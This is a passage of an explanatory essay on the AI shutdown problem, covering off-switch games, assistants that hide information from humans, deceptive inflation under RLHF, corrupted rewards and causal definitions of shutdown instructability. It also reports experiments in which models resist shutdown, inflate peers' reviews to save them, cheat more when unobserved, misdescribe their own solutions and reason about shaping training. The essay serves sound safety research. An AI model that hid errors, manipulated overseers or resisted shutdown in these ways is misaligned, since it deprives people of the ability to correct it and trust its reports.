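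Garber and colleagues explain this by which sets of states the players can pick out between them. No pair of policies could run the script everywhere except in the −5 cell with the coarse reading, but one pair can with the full reading, and it has the agent act alone on type A. New information makes new sets available, and the best of them may involve more waiting or less.

Giving the agent less information can backfire in the same way. In their example, an agent offers to fix all the bugs in a user's code. For a novice this is worth +2, +3 or +4, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs. For an expert it is worth −4, −1 or +2. All six cases are equally likely, and the user knows her own skill but not the number of bugs. An agent that can tell all three levels apart waits for the user's decision when there are few or some bugs, because a novice will approve and an expert will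 refuse. It acts without waiting when there are many, because the fix then helps both. The average payoff is 11/6, and no case ends in a loss. An agent that can't distinguish "some" from "many" does best to act in both cases and wait only when there are few bugs, which lowers the average to 5/3. A designer who withheld this information to make the agent defer more often would make it defer less often and reduce the payoff.

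### Messages in either direction

Letting the players talk should help if private information is the problem. Garber and colleagues let each player send the other one message from a fixed list, after observing and before acting. Sending a message does not itself affect the payoff. A longer list never lowers the best achievable payoff, since the players can ignore the extra messages.

If the agent has enough messages to report everything it might have seen, its observations become redundant, and some optimal pair of policies has it always wait for the human's decision, as in the original theorem. If the human can report everything she might have seen, some optimal pair has the agent never wait, because after her report it no longer needs to ask her.

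Reporting part of what it sees can make the agent wait less often. The table below slightly alters one of their examples. The human sees the row, the agent sees the column, and all twelve cells are equally likely.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

- With no messages, the agent always waits. The human approves only in row 4, and they earn 60/12 = 5.
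- With two messages, the agent waits on X and Y, uses the messages to tell the human which it is, and acts alone on Z. They earn 79/12, or about 6.6.
- With three messages, it reports everything and always waits, for 83/12, or about 6.9.

The agent has three things to report but only two messages. It leaves Z unreported and acts without approval in Z, because doing so loses little. If it used the same message for Z as for Y and kept waiting, the agent and human would earn 78/12. (The example printed by Garber and colleagues has, in effect, +2 instead of +3, which makes always waiting tie for best. Changing it to +3 breaks the tie.) If Z becomes more likely and its payoffs shrink in proportion, the probability that the agent waits can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

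Shortening the *human's* list of possible messages can also make the agent wait less often. In one example, a yes-or-no message from the human lets the pair act in every good state and no bad one, for a payoff of 1.3. Without the message, the payoff falls to 1, and the agent waits after only one of its five possible observations.

This last result is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent that waits less may be switching itself off more often rather than acting without approval. Without the human's message, the agent switches itself off after the other four observations and never acts without approval, whereas with the message it sometimes does. Someone worried about agents that evade shutdown should therefore prefer the version without the message, even though the agent waits less in it. The File Deletion Game and the three-version example don't have this ambiguity, because the agent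 there replaces waiting with acting.

### What a question tells the human

In the best pair of policies for the File Deletion Game, the agent asks only about modern scripts. A user who knows this can infer from the question that the script is modern, so asking implicitly sends the user one bit of information. Garber and colleagues suggest interpreting their results in these terms. On this reading, when the available information changes, the most useful bit for the agent to send also changes, and sending it may require fewer questions.

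Real people may not read so much into a question. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who decides on her own observation alone and ignores the fact that the agent asked. The agent knows this and plays its best response. The odd behaviour persists even though it can no longer come from coded signals. In the file deletion, three-version and bug-fixing examples, this human follows the same rule as the optimal one, so the agent acts alone just as often.

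Ignoring the question does change the value of information. An agent that learns more still never lowers the payoff, but a human who learns more can. Suppose the human sees the row, the agent sees the column, and all six cells are equally likely:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Row 2 averages −1/2, so the human approves only in row 1. The agent always waits, and she and the agent earn 2/6 = 1/3. If she can't tell rows 1 and 2 apart, the two rows together average +1/4, and she approves in both. The agent then waits on A and switches itself off on B, and she and the agent earn 3/6 = 1/2, more than when she can tell the rows apart.

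Her habit of ignoring the question causes the loss. If she saw the exact row and understood that the agent asks only on A, she would also approve in row 2 and earn the full 1/2. But an agent that can't change her habits has a reason to prefer that she see less, even though it shares her goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act on such reasons.

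Tong calculates the value of the same habit for the warehouse robot that has detected a failing shelf bracket. Each question lowers the payoff by 100, and the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator would want a hazardous retrieval stopped. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, asking in the hazardous case raises the expected payoff by 0.5 · 840 − 100 = 320 compared with going ahead. Hazards arise 30% of the time, so the understanding is worth an average of 96 per retrieval. Asking is better than going ahead whenever the chance that the operator would object exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. The frequency of hazards doesn't affect this threshold, because the operator can infer the hazard from the question.

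If the operator treats the question as routine, she steps in only when her own estimate of the hazard exceeds 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%. Her estimate is 30%, so the robot predicts that she would approve. Asking would lose 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead with a retrieval that it knows is dangerous. Tong's robot can only proceed or ask. A robot that could also call off the retrieval itself, as Garber's agent can, might avoid this outcome.

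Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from the outcomes of retrievals. A hazardous retrieval drops or topples something nine times in ten, which never happens with a sound shelf. Otherwise, the pick is normal and some instability follows. That outcome is twice as likely with a bad bracket as with a good one, so it raises her estimate from 30% to 46%. One hazardous retrieval is therefore enough to take her past 34%, but its expected payoff is −840.

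The robot can also ask a question before the operator is ready to take it into account. In Tong's model, the operator answers using the belief she held before the question and updates on what it implied only afterwards. Asking about every hazard then beats never asking if the chance that the operator would object exceeds 12% divided by the discount factor, which is the weight the players give to the next round relative to this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 13%. Tong did not find the best mixture of asking early and learning from accidents.

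### How hard it is to find the best pair

In the original game, each player can work out its move by comparing a few averages. When both sides have private information, each player's best policy depends on the other's, and Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is hard in general. Even deciding whether some pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no algorithm does it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP.

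The proof turns *maximum cut*, a problem known to be hard, into an off-switch game. The problem is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the game, each player sees one randomly chosen point from a network of n points. Acting is worth n² if a link joins the two points, −n⁴ if they are the same point, and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses the points on which it waits, and the human chooses the points on which she approves. The large penalty makes it too risky for the agent to act alone and keeps the two sets from overlapping. The expected payoff then equals the number of links between the sets, so a fast way to find the best pair of sets would also solve maximum cut quickly.

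The problem is easy again if the human decides from her own observation alone and infers nothing from the fact that the agent asked. Averaging the payoffs for each of her observations gives her decision rule, and we can then compute the agent's best response to it.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) finds a similar barrier in an online version of assistance games, the wider family that includes off-switch games. It gives efficient algorithms for the human and the assistant to each learn a policy, and these come within a factor of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

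These are worst-case results, and a table with four cells is easy to solve. But they limit how far a theorem about optimal pairs applies to large problems, where real players will probably play less than optimally. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms that miss the optimum may behave in ways their results don't describe.

### Whether acting alone does any harm

An optimal pair gives the human the highest payoff she can get. If the agent runs legacy scripts without asking because this earns her 7/4 instead of 1, it is unclear why anyone should object.

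Garber and colleagues give two answers to this objection. The first is that it is useful to know when agents have a reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not avoiding it is bad. This is reasonable but doesn't meet the objection. The second answer, which does, is that the payoff function may be only the closest match to what the human acts to maximise, and her full preferences may include things that no such function can express. An agent that avoids shutdown to raise u may then leave her worse off by her own standards.

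This reply departs from the model, in which the human also decides by u. Waiting protects her only if, when asked, she would judge by what she really cares about. Suppose she would, and suppose her true loss from running a legacy script on version 2.0 is x, while the agent counts it as 1. If the agent runs legacy scripts unasked and she understands that its questions are about modern ones, her true payoff is (8 − x)/4. If it always waits, she gets (5 − x)/4 as long as x is below 5. Above that, she refuses everything and gets 0. Always waiting is therefore better for her only if x exceeds 8, which is eight times the agent's estimate.

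In other games, a smaller error in the payoffs is enough to change the result. In the three-version example, forced waiting loses only 1/6, so the result changes if the loss listed as 2 in the table is actually more than 4.

So the objection holds when the payoff function is roughly right and waiting would greatly reduce the payoff, but not when a modest error in the function could outweigh the gain from not waiting. Garber and colleagues leave designers to make that trade-off for each use, which requires an estimate of how wrong the payoff function could be. The game doesn't provide that estimate.

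### The assumptions that remain

Garber and colleagues remove one assumption from the original game and keep several others, most of which they list. They also note that nobody knows how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

**A known game.** Both players know the prior, the payoffs and how each other's observations arise, and their policies must fit together to be optimal. In the game with two numbers, one optimal pair of policies has the agent act on a 1 and wait on a 2, while the human approves on a 1 and refuses on a 2. Swapping the numbers in both policies gives an equally good pair. If the agent follows one pair and the human follows the other, the payoff drops from 3/4 to 0. If the agent always waited, the payoff would be 1/2, and the players would not need to agree on a pair.

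In the partially observable off-switch game, asking a question does not lower the payoff. Suppose instead that each question lowers it by c. In the File Deletion Game, an agent that reports the type of script and always waits then earns 2 − c, while one that runs legacy scripts without asking earns 7/4 − c/2. Full communication therefore restores constant waiting only when c is below 1/2.

The game ends after the agent asks once, so the agent can't learn from a refusal or set up a later question. Overman and Bayati allow many steps but let both players see the state. Combining many steps with private information on both sides makes the problem much harder. Finding the best policies for the general class of such problems is NEXP-complete, which is well beyond NP-complete. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies the longer game with a different kind of agent, one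 that ranks its objectives.

An agent that shares the human's payoff gains nothing by misreporting what it saw to a human who makes the best use of its reports. In the model in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human sends the agent examples of her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers, and the agent learns her tastes from them. She has no incentive to lie either, though a cost of sending messages can change the best strategy.

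The result on full communication depends heavily on this. Suppose 70% of users have version 2.0, and the agent gets a reward for every script that runs. If it reports truthfully, users run half of its scripts. If it calls every script modern, the users with version 2.0 run them all, and the share of scripts that run rises to 70%. The agent still waits for approval every time, so it scores perfectly on deference, but the users' average payoff falls from 2.2 to 1.4.

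## Agents that influence what the human sees

In the partially observable off-switch game, the human's observations depend on chance, and the agent can add to them only by asking a question or sending a message. Real agents have more influence because they write logs, filter search results and summarise their own work. Emmons and colleagues study this influence in a *partially observable assistance game*, where a human and an assistant act over many steps and share a reward that depends on preferences only the human knows. Both players' actions can affect what each observes. The assistant has no goal of its own, so if it hides something, that is because hiding raises the human's expected reward.

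### What counts as interference

An action is *observation-interfering* if another available action would have had the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if garbling the first can produce the second, but not the reverse. An assistant that skips a slow diagnostic to meet a deadline doesn't count as interfering, because running the diagnostic would have had a different effect on the state or the reward.

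Interference doesn't always create false beliefs. In the example of the deleted error messages, a human who knows the assistant's policy becomes less certain but isn't misled. Emmons and colleagues therefore avoid the word "deception".

### Hiding things to pass on information

An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes. Suppose it is installing CUDA, a software toolkit for graphics processors, on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −1/2 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 1/2 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging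 on, even though the log reveals its failures.

The general proof starts with an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant interferes. It then replaces each interfering action with its more informative alternative. The human can blur the new observation herself and then act as before. The states and rewards don't change, so the new pair is also optimal.

An assistant that knows something the user doesn't may have to interfere with what she sees. In another example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA and picks one to install. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. If three of ten available versions are compatible, she picks a working one 30% of the time from the full list and every time from a list of only those three. Every optimal pair of policies for this game involves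 removing entries. She doesn't have to know about the filtering or decode anything, since she just chooses from what she sees.

The incentive disappears if the assistant can tell her everything it has seen with no drawback. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because reading messages takes time and people may not understand what an assistant tells them. A user who doesn't know the list is filtered will also conclude that the other seven versions don't exist. This could mislead her in a later decision, an effect the game doesn't count.

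### Why information still never hurts

For a single decision-maker, free information never lowers the best achievable expected payoff, because she can ignore it. The CUDA list looks like a counterexample, since a user who sees more of it does worse.

The puzzle comes from judging each action in isolation, because a deletion viewed that way only removes information. But the assistant uses what it knows to delete the incompatible entries, so a user who knows this policy learns from the short list which versions will work. The full list would not have told her that. The short list also leaves out facts that the full list contains, so neither list gives her all the information in the other.

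Emmons and colleagues therefore add a definition for whole policies. An assistant interferes *at the policy level* if another policy would have the same effects on states and rewards but give a more informative observation to a human who knows the policy. Filtering the list is not interference by this definition, but declining to try a door can be. If the assistant knows that the door is locked, visibly trying it would show the human that it is locked without affecting states or rewards.

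They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level. As before, the human can blur a more informative observation herself. This extends the single-person theorem to two people with a shared goal, but it requires the human to adjust to the assistant's policy. In one of the off-switch examples of Garber and colleagues, the human did worse with better information because she did not adjust in this way and ignored what a question implied.

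### Hiding things to learn what the human wants

Suppose a user is choosing between two CPU machines on a cluster, one AMD and one Intel, and slightly prefers one brand. She also strongly prefers either CPU or GPU machines, but the assistant doesn't know which, and it will later have to choose between the two types for her. If it makes one of the CPU machines look like a GPU machine, her choice will reveal which type she prefers.

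If the right brand is worth 1 and the right type is worth 10, the false label loses 1/2 on average by making her choose the brand blindly. But it gains 5 by making the assistant's later choice right every time instead of half the time. With ten later choices the gain is 50, so the more choices the assistant will make for her, the more it gains from misinforming her once.

This game has an optimal pair of policies with no interference. The user could pick the first machine if she likes GPUs and the second if she doesn't, whatever their brands. But she and the assistant would have to agree on this code in advance, and she would have to disregard her preference between the two machines. If she simply picks the machine she likes better, the assistant's best response is to interfere, at both the action and the policy level. A free channel from the assistant to the user doesn't help, because she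 has the information the assistant lacks. With free channels in both directions, they need neither the code nor interference.

### Hiding details from a human who makes mistakes

Human error can give an assistant an incentive to interfere with what the human sees, even when neither has private information. Suppose a user must choose one of two flags for a terminal command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which shows only which flag is better. After reading the summary, she values the better flag at 4.

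Suppose she is noisily rational, as in the off-switch game, with β = 1. With the summary she picks the better flag 98.2% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual she earns 0.73 when the better flag is worth 1 and 6.99 when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. She errs more often with the manual when the stakes are low, and erring less often when they are high doesn't make up for it.

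Emmons and colleagues prove that for every level of noise, some game has this incentive, but this doesn't mean that summaries are usually better. For example, if the better flag were worth 0.5 or 1.5, the manual would yield 0.77 and the summary 0.73. The incentive also depends on the human making mistakes in this particular pattern, and the researchers did not test it on people.

### How much an assistant should hide

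In their experiment, a human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some of them. Before she chooses, the assistant hides a fixed number of products, starting with those it expects to have the lowest second attribute. She never picks a hidden product and judges the rest by their first attribute.

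They simulated each setting 30,000 times. With the assistant seeing two attributes, they varied the human from one who chose almost at random to one who almost always picked the highest attribute in view. They also varied the number of attributes the assistant saw from zero to five. The average payoffs at the extremes can be calculated exactly:

| Products hidden | Human picks at random, assistant sees 2 | Human picks highest in view, assistant sees 0 | Same human, assistant sees 2 | Same human, assistant sees 5 |
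|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | **1.33** | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | **1.35** | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | **1.42** |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | **1.42** |
| 4 | **1.21** | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The simulations showed the same pattern. An assistant with no private information should hide nothing, and one with more private information should hide more products. There is a limit, because hiding a product also wastes what the human knows about it. If the human chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide all but one product.

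In that case she still makes the final choice, but the assistant has in effect determined it. An agent that always waits for approval, like the one that called every script modern, could determine a shutdown decision in the same way.

### Training on ratings of partly seen work

Emmons and colleagues assume an assistant that already has the right goal. Developers often have to train that goal into a model using human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues analyse what happens when raters see only part of the work sessions they compare. A rater forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the session with the higher expected reward under that belief, but the training algorithm treats her choice as if she had seen everything.

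Let G be the true total reward of a session and G_obs the total that the rater estimates from what she saw. Averaging over the sessions that a policy produces gives its true value J and its apparent value J_obs. Training maximises J_obs. A session's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and its underestimation error is the reverse. Two kinds of failure are defined by comparison with a reference policy, here the best one by true value:

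- *Deceptive inflation* means that the average overestimation error is higher and so is the apparent value.
- *Overjustification* means that the average underestimation error is lower and so is the true value. Their analogy is a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work she did last week and leaves no time to plan the next.

They prove that if the trained policy isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look optimal, then the trained policy must show at least one of these failures. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The trained policy looks better than the optimal policy but is worse, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error than the optimal policy, which is deceptive inflation, a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification, or both.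 The theorem assumes that the state fully determines what the rater sees and that the agent sees the state.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts another 1. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Her *suspicion* is the probability she gives to a hidden failure. The highest value in each group is in bold.

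| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try, and log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 50% | Try, and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| 20% | Stop after drivers | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| 20% | Try, and log errors | −1 | −1 | **−1** |
| 20% | Try, and hide errors | −1.8 | **0.6** | −1.3 |

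When the rater's suspicion is 50%, training selects the policy that hides errors in both groups. Logging errors looks better than hiding them only when suspicion exceeds 5/6 (about 83%). More suspicion fixes the problem when installation succeeds half the time. When it succeeds one time in five, the agent should stop after the drivers, but stopping looks like a cover-up to a suspicious rater. Training then selects the policy that attempts the installation and logs errors, even though the attempt will probably fail, which is overjustification.

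An agent can exploit a rater's optimism without hiding any errors. In a second example, successful installations of the NumPy library produce no log entry. If the rater is 90% confident that a missing entry means success, the trained agent skips the installation and still receives most of the credit for a successful one.

These errors matter for shutdown if the person who reads the log also decides when to intervene. Suppose she intervenes whenever she thinks a session is worth less than −3. A logged CUDA failure is worth −4, so she intervenes. With 50% suspicion, she values a session with a hidden failure at −2 and leaves the agent running, although the session is actually worth −5.

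She makes this error because she doesn't know the policy. When the agent hides every failure and never stops early, a log that doesn't mention CUDA always means a hidden failure, so her suspicion should be 100%. Lang and colleagues note that if raters knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. They call this case unrealistic, and people who knew a policy that well would have little need to rate its sessions.

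A more practical remedy is to build the rater's limited view into the training algorithm. Her ratings then determine the true reward up to a constant, except for differences that never affect her estimate of any session she could see. In four tests with a simulated rater, standard training produced a wrong policy every time. The corrected version produced the right one three times, though the paper attributes one of those successes to luck. It failed on the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the ratings don't determine the reward for each case. The corrected algorithm also requires knowing what raters believe when they see a given log. If the ratings leave no ambiguity about the reward, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward.

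### Corrupted reward channels

A reward can also be wrong because it is corrupted before the agent observes it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In their model, the agent sees the state correctly, but a corruption function may change the reward it observes in that state. Unlike random noise, this error doesn't average out, because the sensor gives the same false reading every time the robot is in the shower.

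*Regret* measures how much true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the true reward function. If every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen. In one world, the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen. In the mirror world, they are 1 and 0.2. Different faults produce the same readings in both worlds, so the robot can't tell them apart. Always choosing the kitchen loses 0.8 per step in the mirror world, and always choosing the shower loses 0.8 per step in the first. The robot's best protection is to split its time equally, which loses an average of 0.4 per step in either world, half of the worst case.

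Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can move freely, that high rewards are common and that at most two states are corrupt. Under these assumptions, if ten states might be corrupt, an agent can still lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step. This applies even to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, because it cannot find out which readings are false.

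Richer data can solve this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being there, so it has no other reading to check a false one against. A supervisor's evaluation, a human demonstration or a story can provide evidence about a state the agent isn't in. Suppose at most q states corrupt the readings taken from them. If the agent can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, it can learn the true reward in a finite expected time. With one corrupt state, observing each reward from three states is enough, because the two accurate readings outnumber the false one. If the agent then maximises expected true reward, its average regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

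Everitt and colleagues assume here that an error depends on where the agent is. This is plausible for a faulty sensor but less so for a person who misreads every silent log, because her mistake looks the same from every viewpoint. The agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every source is wrong in the same way. A second review of the CUDA sessions would therefore help only if the reviewer could see something the first rater couldn't, such as the suppressed messages. The limit q is also fixed in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that can corrupt more sources.

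### Experiments on current models

Shutdown tests on language models mostly concern the shutdown command rather than what the human sees. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) describes tests in which models worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. They counted as resisting if they still managed to answer later problems. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Rates varied widely between models and depended on the wording of the instruction. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that usually come from a developer, than when it was in the user's message.

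The cause of the shutdown resistance is disputed. In a follow-up analysis described in BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, researchers at Google DeepMind attributed it to ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation. An earlier account of the tests, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, describes a prompt under which allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Thorstad thinks the results for twelve of the models could well be evidence against widespread resistance.

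These tests are relevant to the assumption that a command reaches the agent as the human gave it. The warning was plain, so a model that resisted had either misjudged what the instructions required or understood them and carried on. The rates alone are not enough to tell which. A script carried out the shutdown and no human had to decide anything, so the tests don't show whether a model would try to change what a human sees before she decides.

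Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports an experiment on AI managers in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven showed significant rates of "peer-preservation", which included inflating another agent's performance review when a poor review might lead to its shutdown. This matters for the assumption that the human sees what the agent has done, because a company that uses one agent to supervise another sees the second agent's work through the first agent's reports. The experiment doesn't establish how often a person reading such a review would make the wrong decision, or whether she would learn to discount it.

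Other evidence concerns the assumption that the human knows the agent's policy. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Someone who relied on the labelled test would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the label by a factor of almost five. The result covers one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

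The same post describes how a model's account misled a reviewer. Automatic graders had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. After skimming the runs and the model's explanations, peralice at first thought the graders had bugs, but then looked more closely and found that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. Peralice could find the error because the code was available, whereas a rater who saw only the explanation, like the one in the CUDA example, could not have found it.

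A model may also behave well in training because it is reasoning about the training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reviewed transcripts from Apollo Research's standard evaluations of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. They noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models, such as by considering that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely later. Nobody had prompted this, and the test environments didn't mention training. The model appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over.

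Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward during reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI had seen such reasoning become so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. If a model acts on this reasoning, its record in training reveals less about what it will do after release, and a human who relies on that record doesn't know its policy. That would undermine vigilance, under which the human's requests are judged against what the agent will actually do. The GLM-5.3 transcripts don't show that the model's reasoning preserved its goals through any training update. Højmark and Newman want developers to look for such reasoning throughout training, since the finished model may no longer show how its goals were formed.

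## Human control defined by causal models

A human who lets an agent run because of its good record is relying on her knowledge of its policy. Carey and Everitt built that reliance into a definition of control. They take whatever policy an agent has and give three conditions under which the agent does the human no harm on average, whereas work on off-switch games derives what the best possible agent would do.

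### The shutdown problem as a causal model

A *structural causal influence model* represents a situation as a set of variables. A fixed function determines each variable from other variables and random noise, except the agent's decisions, which its policy sets based on what it observes. An *intervention*, written do(...), overrides one of these functions and sets the variable directly. Interventions distinguish a variable's effects from things that are only correlated with it.

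A shutdown problem contains the causal chain D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U:

- D₁ is what the agent does before the human decides.
- H is the human's request, and H = 0 means that she asks for shutdown.
- D₂ is the agent's response.
- S records whether the agent and any subagents have shut down, and S = 0 means that they have.
- U is the human's utility.

The links can run through further variables. For instance, placing a microphone between H and D₂ lets the model represent both the human's request and the press signal that reaches the agent. Separating D₂ from S lets it also represent an agent that tries to stop but can't, because it has built a subagent that ignores commands. The human may follow any rule, rational or not, when making requests.

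Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot that aims to keep people talking. A user is equally likely to enjoy the conversation or dislike it. She asks the chatbot to continue if she enjoys the conversation and to stop if she dislikes it, unless the chatbot manipulates her into asking for the opposite. Continuing is worth 1 to her if she enjoys the conversation and −1 if she doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys her without manipulating her gives her 1/2 on average. One that manipulates her and then obeys gives her −1/2 on average, because it continues only the conversations she dislikes.

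### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent is *obedient* if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The intervention matters because it covers requests that the human would not normally make. A weaker version, obedience *on distribution*, covers only requests that arise, so an agent could satisfy it by preventing requests.

Obedience depends on what the human does, whether or not the agent perceives it. An agent that is willing to obey but can't hear an instruction because its microphone is broken therefore counts as disobedient. Soares and colleagues' formal desiderata depend instead on the signal that the shutdown button has been pressed.

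For *vigilance*, let x be everything the human has observed when she decides, and let U₀ be the utility she would get if the agent shut down. She is vigilant if

E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies H = 0.

A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever continuing is worse in expectation, though she may also ask when she doesn't need to. The agent *ensures vigilance* if she is vigilant with probability 1.

An obedient agent with a vigilant human can still do harm by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent has rearranged a hospital's records so that continuing is worth −10 and shutting it down is worth −50. A vigilant human leaves it running. Carey and Everitt therefore add *caution*:

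E[U₀] ≥ 0.

They call an agent that meets all three conditions *shutdown instructable*.

### Why the conditions prevent harm on average

Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if E[U] ≥ 0, where 0 stands for a neutral outcome. Their Proposition 6 shows that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof goes through the possible values of x one at a time.

If continuing is no worse than shutdown given x, then E[U | x] ≥ E[U₀ | x] by definition. If it is worse, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent stops, so she gets U₀ and the two sides are equal. Averaging over x gives

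E[U] = Σₓ P(x) E[U | x] ≥ Σₓ P(x) E[U₀ | x] = E[U₀] ≥ 0.

The last step of the proof is caution, and the step before it works because the human makes her observations before the agent responds, so the response can't change them. Obedience on distribution is enough because the proof uses only requests that the human actually makes.

Vigilance requires the human to make the choice that is best on average across the states that fit what she has seen, so she doesn't need to know the actual state. That average depends on what the agent does in those states, and the definition uses the agent's actual policy, past and future. If she assumes a different policy, she may calculate the wrong average.

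### An agent that always reports "safe"

Suppose a task is worth +10 in good conditions and −20 in bad ones, and shutdown is worth 0. The agent can see the conditions but reports "safe" every time. It always stops on request and otherwise carries out the task. The table shows what three different humans get on average.

| Human | 30% of cases are bad | 40% of cases are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the conditions herself | 7 | 6 |
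| Sees only the report and knows it is empty | 1 | 0 |
| Sees only the report and trusts it | 1 | −2 |

When 30% of cases are bad, continuing is worth 0.7 · 10 − 0.3 · 20 = 1, so a vigilant human may let the agent run. The theorem holds, and she gains on average. She would gain 7 if she could see which cases are bad, so the agent's empty reports reduce her average gain by 6 per task without violating any of the three conditions. The agent remains shutdown instructable even though it goes ahead with tasks it can see are bad, because the definition's standard for her decision is based on her information, not the agent's.

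When 40% of cases are bad, continuing is worth −2. A human who knows the report is empty asks for shutdown and gets 0, so the guarantee still holds. A human who trusts the report thinks continuing is worth 10, lets the agent run, and loses 2 per task. She isn't vigilant, so Proposition 6 doesn't apply. Both humans have seen the same thing and face the same agent, but the agent is shutdown instructable only with the first. Carey and Everitt accept this and describe instructability as a joint property of the agent and the human.

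A false belief about the policy doesn't always lead to a lapse in vigilance. In the 30% case, the trusting human is just as wrong about the agent, but she makes the same decision as the human who knows the agent's policy. Suppose instead that 40% of cases are bad, and that the agent reports a fraction f of the bad cases as safe and the rest truthfully. A human who believes every report gets 6 − 8f on average. She remains vigilant as long as f is at most 3/4, because continuing after a "safe" report is still worthwhile. So the guarantee holds despite a good deal of lying, provided that the lies don't change what she ought to do.

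A human can also be vigilant without knowing anything, by always asking for shutdown. This satisfies the theorem, but the agent does no work. Carey and Everitt note that a human who knows more about the agent's future policy can stay vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

### Manipulation that the definition allows

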